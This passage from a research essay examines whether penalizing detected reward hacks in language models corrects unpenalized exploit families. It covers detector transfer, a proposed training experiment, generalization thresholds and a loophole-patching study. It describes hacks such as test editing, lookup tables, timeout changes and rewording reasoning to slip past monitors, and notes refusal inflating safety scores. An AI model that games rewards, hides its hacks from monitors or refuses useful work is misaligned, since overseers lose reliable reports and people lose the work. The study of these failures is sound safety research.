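Variety did help with scheming and hidden tool use, where recall was 23 and 17 points higher than the union's. Recall on jailbreaks was 7 points lower, and the other four types changed little. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some unfamiliar failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

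The union has an advantage in this comparison. Each narrow classifier may flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so six of them together may flag up to 6%, while the broad classifier flags only 1%. The two large gains are therefore more impressive, and a small deficit doesn't show that variety failed. The broad classifier beat the best single narrow classifier on all seven types, though by less than 3 points on five of them.

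Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other models. Variety improved recall on scheming in all of them, but on hidden tool use it clearly helped only the Gemma models. For the remaining five types, the union caught more failures than the broad classifier in 20 of 30 comparisons. Mixing types could also weaken the effect of a useful one. With Qwen2.5-32B, training on hidden tool use alone gave 27.6% recall on missing tools, while training on all six types gave 7.3%.

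The broad classifiers also had more training data, so the comparison controls for similarity but not for the amount of data. The six types other than scheming contain 9,229 conversations in total. The amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation, because the most useful single type for detecting scheming was jailbreaks, the smallest set, with 583 conversations.

### Penalties reach only what the detector catches

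A classifier's recall on unfamiliar failures matters for penalties because an undetected hack keeps its full reward. Suppose a hack earns 1, the penalty λ is 2, and the detector catches a share q of attempts to use it. The hack's average reward is then 1 − 2q. If q rose from 23.5% to 40.7%, as recall did for hidden tool use, the average reward would fall from 0.53 to 0.19. An honest failure earns 0, so a model that couldn't solve the task would still benefit from hacking. If q rose from 58.4% to 81.6%, as it did for scheming, the average reward would fall from −0.17 to −0.63.

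Detectors trained on reward hacks also transfer unevenly. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets of hacked and honest attempts and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. Fine-tuning raised the average AUC from 0.859 to 0.895, but the change ranged from a gain of 0.239 on one dataset to a loss of 0.140 on another, and the fine-tuned detectors made some of their errors with much greater confidence. The experiment didn't compare training on five datasets with training on one, so it doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

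A change of format was much harder for the detector. After training on free-form responses, its AUC was 0.997 on other free-form responses but fell from 0.587 to 0.445 on multiple-choice questions. Training on multiple-choice questions reduced its AUC on free-form responses from 0.783 to 0.492, about the same as guessing.

Off-the-shelf language models detect some families of reward hack better than others. The four most accurate models that Quan and colleagues tested on every dataset detected reward tampering with 98% to 100% accuracy. Their accuracy was only 54% to 72% on environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout setting so that a failing test passes, though this was measured on at most 43 examples. Penalties based on these detectors would nominally cover both families but would apply much less consistently to environment exploitation.

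Developers could instead flag anything unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues added two measures of how much a conversation differs from the training data, which raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. But the combined system flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations in Swahili. In a version with only one of the two measures, adding 20 Swahili conversations to the training data reduced these false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%. A penalty based on unfamiliarity could likewise punish honest but unusual solutions until developers added similar ones to the detector's training data.

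### More source models or more benchmarks

The benefit of variety may also depend on what varies. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent will succeed at a task from its actions and the responses it receives. For each new task, the network gets a few labeled successes and failures, then classifies other attempts by whether they are closer to the successes or the failures. It predicts success rather than hacking, but the researchers separately varied which language models made the training attempts and which benchmarks supplied the tasks. They trained every version for the same number of rounds.

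On attempts by a model absent from training, the average AUC rose from 0.795 with one source model to 0.835 with two. Some of this gain could come from similarity, since two source models are more likely than one to include a good match for the unseen model. Choosing the better of the two single-source networks for each unseen model gives an average of 0.807, which still leaves about 0.028 of the 0.040 gain.

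Gill and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to the variety of models, because all the models attempted the same tasks. But they kept only tasks on which a model had enough successes and failures. For the function-calling benchmark, this filter left 36 training tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding a source model could therefore add usable tasks as well as variety.

Using more benchmarks didn't help with an unseen one:

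| Benchmark tested | Better of the two others alone | Both others together | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| Function calling | 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.807 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.678 |

In every case, a network with random weights did better than one trained on other benchmarks. But a network trained on all three did nearly as well on each as a specialized one. The experiment covered only three models and three benchmarks, but it suggests that a hack detector might work on a new model and still need examples from each new environment.

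Even within an environment, some changes affect detectors more than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that detectors lost little accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but that removing known tools from their training data reversed their ranking, and the thresholds researchers set during training stopped working. An experiment on penalties should therefore vary tasks, tools and exploit families separately.

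### An experiment with a fixed number of penalties

To test penalties directly, researchers could randomly divide sixteen exploit families into four groups of four and penalize each model in 1,200 episodes.

| Penalized episodes | Models to train |
|---|---|
| 1 family × 1,200 | 16, one for each family |
| 4 families × 300 | 4, one for each group |
| 12 families × 100 | 4, each leaving out one group |

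This design requires 24 models, and each family is held out from one of the twelve-family models. The researchers can compare that model with twelve single-family models and three four-family models that together cover the same twelve families.

Let h₀ be the rate at which the starting model uses a held-out family, and h the rate after penalties. The reduction is R = (h₀ − h)/h₀, which is the headroom closed if a perfect score means never using the hack. The benefit of variety beyond similarity is then

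V = R(twelve families) − R(best single family)

Suppose a model persuades the judge in 40% of attempts before any penalties. Penalties for test editing, lookup tables and early exits, each given to a separate model, reduce this to 38%, 36% and 39%. Penalties for misleading code comments reduce it to 20%. A model with penalties for all four persuades the judge 22% of the time. That is much better than the single-family average of about 33%, but slightly worse than penalizing misleading comments alone. The mixture would still be useful to developers who didn't know which family to choose, but it wouldn't show that variety had taught a more general lesson. (These figures are invented.)

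The union of failures doesn't suit this experiment well. The equivalent here would count a task as corrected if any of the twelve single-family models avoided hacking on it, but a language model may hack on one attempt at a task and not on the next. If each of the twelve hacked 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would avoid hacking on 93% of tasks by chance.

Picking the best of twelve models creates a smaller problem of the same kind. If all twelve had a true hacking rate of 50% and the researchers tested each on 100 attempts, the one with the best score would appear about 8 points better than it was. They can avoid this by choosing the best model on half of the test tasks and measuring its hacking rate on the other half.

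Keeping the number of penalties fixed will be harder, because a model penalized for a single family of hacks may soon stop using it. Researchers could train every model on stored examples of hacked attempts, which guarantees an equal number of penalties. They could also run ordinary reinforcement learning with equal numbers of attempts and record how many penalties each model receives. If variety helped only in the ordinary runs, its main benefit would probably be that the model kept producing hacks to penalize. With either method, every model needs the same amount of unpenalized training.

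The starting model must also use hacks from all sixteen families, and researchers would probably have to train it to do so. That training could link otherwise unrelated families and make transfer look easier than it is. Training a second starting model with separate sets of examples for different families would give some indication of how much this matters.

In one version of the experiment, the training tasks should offer no opportunity to use the held-out hacks, to test whether the penalties transfer at all. In another, the held-out hacks should be available, undetected and fully rewarded, which is the situation developers face. A correction that succeeds only in the first version may not survive further training.

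All 24 models would first train in one environment with one phrasing. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with twelve environments and one phrasing, and again with one environment and twelve phrasings, always with 1,200 penalties. This would require 72 models, plus any repeats to measure random variation. Each hack should be possible in every environment, because otherwise adding a family would also add an environment. Testing the held-out families in both familiar and new environments would show whether a model had learned to avoid hacks only in its training setting.

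### False signs of broad correction

A model that refuses every coding task has a hacking rate of zero. Chen and colleagues found that refusal can easily improve a safety score. In their single-benchmark jailbreak searches, they rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Without this check, the searches would have favored methods that made the model less useful. With one rejected method, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, and the minimum for acceptance was 58%.

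Researchers should therefore count honest solutions as well as hacks, including on tasks where the right action looks like a hack, such as repairing a faulty test.

Hacking can also fall because the model has become less capable. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports both hacking and coding ability. The model can edit the scoring program when hacking is measured but not when coding ability is, so hacked passes don't count toward the coding score. All ten methods selected in Chen and colleagues' main searches passed a coarse capability check, even though each lowered the score for following precise instructions, by up to 12 points.

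A model may instead learn to recognize tests by their layout or wording. In their larger searches, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models more aware of being evaluated. An experiment on penalties could also reject such methods, and could place the held-out flaws in ordinary-looking work from a different source.

Some hacks may continue undetected. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to identify hacked attempts, using a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of legitimate ones. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the model's full reasoning, 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% when they removed all commentary. So if penalties taught a model only to stop mentioning its hacks, the measured hacking rate could fall by about a quarter with no change in actual hacking.

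More data from the same scoring program can't resolve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record has the same distribution whether all accepted answers are correct or some are hacks, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. Researchers need separate evidence, such as hidden tests or a secure scoring program that the model never encounters in training.

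Anthropic's honeypots became less informative once Claude had trained on similar scenarios. Developers can cause a milder version of this problem by using a held-out family to choose between models. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to select methods for further testing, so they treat it as validation data for that purpose and rely on the Petri audit as the final test. The penalty experiment would similarly need a few families that nobody used until the researchers had fixed the design and chosen the models.

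### Why the number of held-out families matters most

Running more episodes makes the result for each held-out family more precise, but it doesn't reveal how penalties affect other families. If the researchers test F families with n episodes each, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√(σ²/F + s²/(Fn))

where σ is how much the true effect differs between families and s is the random variation between episodes. Suppose σ is 20 percentage points and s is 50. Testing four families with 1,000 episodes each gives a standard error of about 10 points. Testing sixteen families with only 50 episodes each gives about 5.3 points, with a fifth as many episodes.

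MOOD's seven test sets contain 10,235 conversations, so the recall measured on each type is fairly precise. For the Gemma 2 9B classifiers, the broad classifier beats the union by 4.9 points on average, but the gains range from −7 to +23, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the seven types are treated as a random sample of possible failures, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −5 to +15 points. It is therefore uncertain whether variety helps with a typical new failure, and testing ten times as many conversations from the same seven types would hardly narrow the interval.

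If the benefit varied as much between exploit families as it did between MOOD's failure types, sixteen held-out families would give a margin of error of about 6 points either way, enough to detect a large general benefit but not a small one. The true margin would probably be wider, because the four families in each group are tested on the same twelve-family model, and some of the sixteen may be near-copies of each other. The effective number of families therefore matters in testing as well as in training. Chen and colleagues similarly count the underlying scenarios in questions written from templates, rather than every version.

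Success on every held-out family is also limited evidence when only a few are tested. If penalties reduced hacking in all four randomly chosen held-out families, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of families where the method works would be only 47%. With sixteen successes in sixteen families, the bound would be 83%. Both figures apply only to the kinds of family that researchers know how to build and test.

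## Whether any level of coverage makes correction general

Suppose developers keep adding exploit families to the penalized set, and after each addition they measure how often the model uses the families they haven't penalized. This held-out rate could follow three different curves. The invented figures below assume a rate of 40% before any penalties.

| Penalized families | Steady decline | Decline to a floor | Sudden drop |
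|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 34% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 39% |
| 10 | 26% | 19% | 39% |
| 20 | 17% | 18% | 37% |
| 40 | 7% | 18% | 2% |

If the decline is steady, penalizing each additional family reduces hacking somewhat, and developers can weigh that reduction against the resources needed to detect that family. If hacking levels off after the tenth family, penalizing more families is wasted effort, and the remaining hacks need a different remedy, such as a more secure scoring program. A sudden drop would mean that penalties barely reduce hacking in unseen families until the model learns a general rule, after which penalizing more families adds little.

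A small experiment could easily mislead developers about which curve applies. At ten families, the sudden-drop curve looks like a failure and the floor curve looks like the best of the three, but by forty families their order has reversed.

Nobody has published such a curve for reward hacks. The jailbreak experiment that trained on up to twelve styles of attack found no significant decline, which would fit either a floor or the flat stretch before a sudden drop. The shared-feature model gives a gradual decline, or a floor when the training setting has its own marker. It can't produce a sudden drop, although sudden drops occur in some other learning problems.

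### Thresholds in other learning problems

The best-known example is from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023). *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* studies how a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights. The prompt gave up to 16 inputs with their outputs, computed from the weights plus some noise, and the model had to predict the next output. The researchers trained a small transformer only on a fixed number of randomly drawn tasks, then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

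A model can do well in training by memorizing the tasks and working out which one the prompt matches, or by estimating the weights from scratch, which works for any task. The model memorized when trained on up to about 64 tasks and moved toward the general method when trained on more. The researchers located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of the same tasks made the model memorize more closely below this threshold, but made it better at new tasks above it.

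If penalties worked this way, a developer whose coverage was below the threshold would not make correction more general by penalizing the same families of hacks more often, because the model would only learn more precisely which hacks to avoid.

Memorizing fits the training tasks better than the general method does, so the model generalized only because it did not fit its training data as closely as possible. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, lowered the threshold for generalizing, but larger transformers had a higher threshold. This is discouraging for large language models, which have plenty of room to store exceptions.

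Later work has found the same transition in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for drawing balls from urns as well as for regression. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports it when the training tasks follow a structured pattern, regardless of which tasks the researchers use for testing. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on few tasks gets worse at new ones as training continues, while a model trained on many keeps improving.

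Generalization can also be temporary. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes models that first learn a general method and later switch to memorizing. The paper's hypothesis is that this switch stops happening above about 7,000 tasks. Below that number, the time until a model memorizes grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tasks, so a model trained on 6,000 tasks would take about four times as long to memorize as one trained on 5,000. A held-out test run soon after penalties are applied could therefore show a broad correction that later training erodes.

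Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, came closest to the design needed to answer the question about penalties, because they varied only the number of kinds of task and kept every training set at a million examples. They trained small transformers to follow instructions such as "replace aa with bac" in a string of letters. Models trained on fewer than 300 different instructions failed on new ones, however many examples of each they had seen, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. When some instructions didn't apply to the string and the model had to leave it unchanged, about 400 were enough.

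When a few instructions supplied most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 instructions became much less accurate on new ones, but models trained on 10,000 or more lost little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the instructions to one pattern, such as strings of repeated characters. Models trained on 500 or fewer of these never learned to follow less restricted instructions. This suggests that penalizing hundreds of ways to edit a test file might do very little to teach a model not to use lookup tables.

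### Many tasks or different tasks

Training tasks can vary in number and in how much they differ from each other. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied both in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each of their regression tasks had ten weights, which they treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers on directions within a given angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on all directions outside that angle.

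Training on angles up to about 120° produced a model that worked in every direction. With noisy data, the angle had to be about 135°. Narrower training gave good results mainly inside the trained region. In a set of 480 models trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each, training on many similar tasks could produce a model that handled new tasks within the trained region but failed outside it.

Full generalization required nearly complete coverage. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a fixed direction, and more than 99% lie within 135°. Partial improvement outside the trained region began much earlier, at around 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions, so part of the benefit came gradually even though the problem has a sharp transition.

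### Gradual improvement in games

Experiments with game-playing agents show no sudden drop in failures as the number of training levels increases. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. All agents trained for the same number of steps, and only the number of different levels varied. The table gives the share of new levels the agents completed.

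| Training levels | Simpler network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% |

Performance on the training levels did not reveal the problem. When trained on 100 levels, both networks completed more than 99% of those levels but only about two thirds of new ones.

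The next year, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 16 games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents played a fixed, unlimited sequence of levels and had to complete each one to reach the next. They rarely got past the twentieth level, and they learned almost nothing that helped on other levels. Penalties have the same limitation when the model tries only a few of the hacks the detector covers.

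The counts in these experiments run from hundreds to tens of thousands, whereas the most detailed list of reward hacks so far, by Deshpande and colleagues, has 54 kinds. A language model probably needs fewer kinds than these counts suggest. Most of the networks in the experiments started from random parameters, while a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about cheating and may represent many hacks as the same sort of act. Penalizing a few families of hacks might be enough to teach it a general rule, but nobody has tested this.

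A more serious difference is that nearly all these tests draw new tasks from the same source as the training tasks. New regression weights come from the same distribution, and new game levels from the same generator. New reward hacks, however, depend on whatever flaws the next scoring program has.

### Estimating how much the known families miss

When new hacks come from the same source as the old ones, developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict what share will belong to families they have never seen. The estimate is the share of observed hacks whose family has appeared exactly once. Suppose a detector finds 200 hacks in 2,000 episodes, and 14 of them are the only examples of their families. Then about 14/200, or 7%, of further hacks should belong to unseen families. Since the model hacks in 10% of episodes, that is about 0.7% of all episodes.

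The reasoning is that each of those 14 hacks was the first of its family, so their number indicates how often new families still appear.

The estimate is rough with 200 hacks. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same estimator to software testing, cites a proof that its mean squared error is less than 1/n for n observations. The typical error is therefore below about 7 percentage points, a bound as large as the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence, the error is at most 36 points with 200 hacks and 3.6 points with 20,000.

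The estimate covers only hacks that the detector can recognize, and it depends on how developers divide hacks into families. It would be zero for Bercovich and colleagues' eleven categories, because the smallest contains 38 attempts and so none appears just once. But the detector could still miss a new trick that falls into one of these broad categories.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) offers a more useful boundary, under which a failure can count as unseen if the developers' existing fixes would not address it. For penalties, a hack would be new if the current detector would miss it, but developers would then need another way to find it, such as human review.

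Developers who recalculate the estimate after every batch and stop when it looks low will tend to stop after a lucky batch. To address this easy mistake, Li and colleagues also give an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it. They prove that if the system stays fixed and the test tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues, and eventually approaches zero.

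### Why training breaks the estimate

Penalties change the model, so this guarantee no longer applies once training resumes. Suppose the developers in the example penalize every family they have found. The model can't solve 30% of the tasks without hacking, and some undetected hack works on half of those. On that half, the hack is the only way to earn a reward of 1, so a model trained to the highest possible reward would use undetected hacks in 15% of episodes, more than twenty times the estimated 0.7%.

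The rarer a hack is at the start of training, the longer it takes to spread. Suppose a task has only two outcomes, a failure that earns 0 and an undetected hack that earns 1. Under the training rule from the four-outcome example, the hack takes a little over 50 steps of size 1 to go from 1% to 50% of attempts. Starting from 0.1%, it takes a little over 500. After 100 steps, the rarer hack would still be near 0.1%, and developers might conclude that it wasn't growing. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so the model may never try a very rare hack, and then training can't reinforce it.

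Software testers have a similar problem with greybox fuzzing, in which a tool generates inputs for a program based on the results of earlier ones. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and develops estimators that account for it. Developers who penalize hacks have a simpler option. They can stop training and collect a new sample, and the resulting estimate applies until they train the model again.

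### Closing loopholes one after another

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when researchers close each loophole a model finds and then continue training. They built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance and healthcare. Thirty-two were based on real regulations, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 retold the planted cases in invented worlds.

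The model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan. A second language model converted the plan into actions and calculated a score. After each round, the researchers turned every successful loophole into a written patch and added it to the prompt. A plan received zero if it broke any patch and at least 0.5 if it complied with all of them, with more for beating the best score so far and for ranking high among the other plans. The patches therefore worked much like penalties whose coverage grew each time the model found a new loophole.

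In the systems based on real regulations, the trained model found loopholes matching 61% of the historical amendments. The untrained model, given its own growing list of patches in the prompt, matched 43%, so training did more than tell the model what was off limits. However, sampling many plans from the untrained model in one go matched 54%, so the model could already produce many of these loopholes before training.

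Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100:

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds, which is rerouting on a larger scale than in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. But the later loopholes were usually worth less. In the last round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five runs, which suggests the patches were by then blocking nearly everything the model tried.

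The loopholes also belonged to a smaller number of families. Many patches banned only the visible details of a plan, so later plans often used the same trick in a different form. Much of the rerouting therefore stayed within a family, and broader patches might have stopped it sooner.

Larger deductions didn't solve the problem either. The researchers multiplied the points the model lost for bad outcomes, such as an account suspension, by factors from 0 to 20. With larger factors, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many of the historical ones. These deductions applied only to a plan's bad outcomes, though, so they would not have penalized a loophole that had none.

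The most worrying result is that a model trained only on the systems based on real regulations found more of the planted loopholes in the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets. At its best checkpoint, it led by more than 15 points. So training improved the model's general ability to find loopholes, even though patches closed individual ones.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about penalties. The reward favored plans that beat the previous best, which encouraged the model to keep searching. The prompt described how to score points, so the model may not have treated loopholes as cheating. The institutions were simulated, and a language model judged which loopholes matched, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. The experiment also had no training run without patches, so the results can't show whether more patches made the model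 search less.

### When coverage could be enough

Coverage is most likely to be sufficient when the exploits share a cause that developers can check. The file comparison in Countdown-Code, for example, catches even tampering that nobody anticipated. Coverage can also be sufficient when the environment has few flaws. If a model has only a few tools and a simple scoring program, developers may be able to find and penalize every family of exploits that works.

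Detecting more hacks helps much less in an environment that keeps producing new families. The table compares two invented cases in which 7% of hacks belong to unseen families after developers have detected 200 hacks. The closed environment has 75 equally common families. In the open-ended one, the number of known families grows in proportion to the square root of the number of detected hacks, from 28 after 200 hacks to 280 after 20,000.

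| Hacks detected | Unseen share, closed environment | Unseen share, open-ended environment |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 800 | 0.002% | 3.5% |
| 20,000 | Practically 0% | 0.7% |

Doubling the number of detected hacks nearly eliminates the gap in the closed environment, but in the open-ended one, a tenth of the original gap remains even with a hundred times as many. These figures assume that training doesn't make unseen families of hacks more common.

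Real coding work looks more like the open-ended case. The flaws that Bercovich and colleagues found were specific to individual tasks, so new tasks and tools are likely to bring new flaws. Liu and colleagues argue that realistic rules keep yielding loopholes long after planted loopholes run out. Their main results support this only weakly, since the first five loopholes accounted for 93% of the model's eventual matches on the real regulations and 97% on the invented worlds. The longer runs are better evidence, but they included no planted cases for comparison.

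A more capable model can also produce new families of hacks by using flaws that a weaker model would never find. Even a large sample of the weaker model's hacks won't include these, so a level of coverage that was enough for one model may be too low for its successor. But a stronger model might also learn a general rule from fewer families. The evidence conflicts. Larger networks generalized better in the games, but larger transformers needed more tasks to generalize in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments.

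Even a model that has learned a general rule might not keep it. In the regression experiments, memorizing fit the training tasks only slightly better than the general method did, but below the threshold this was enough to make models switch to memorizing. The incentive to hack is larger when a model can't solve a task, because an undetected hack earns full reward instead of none.
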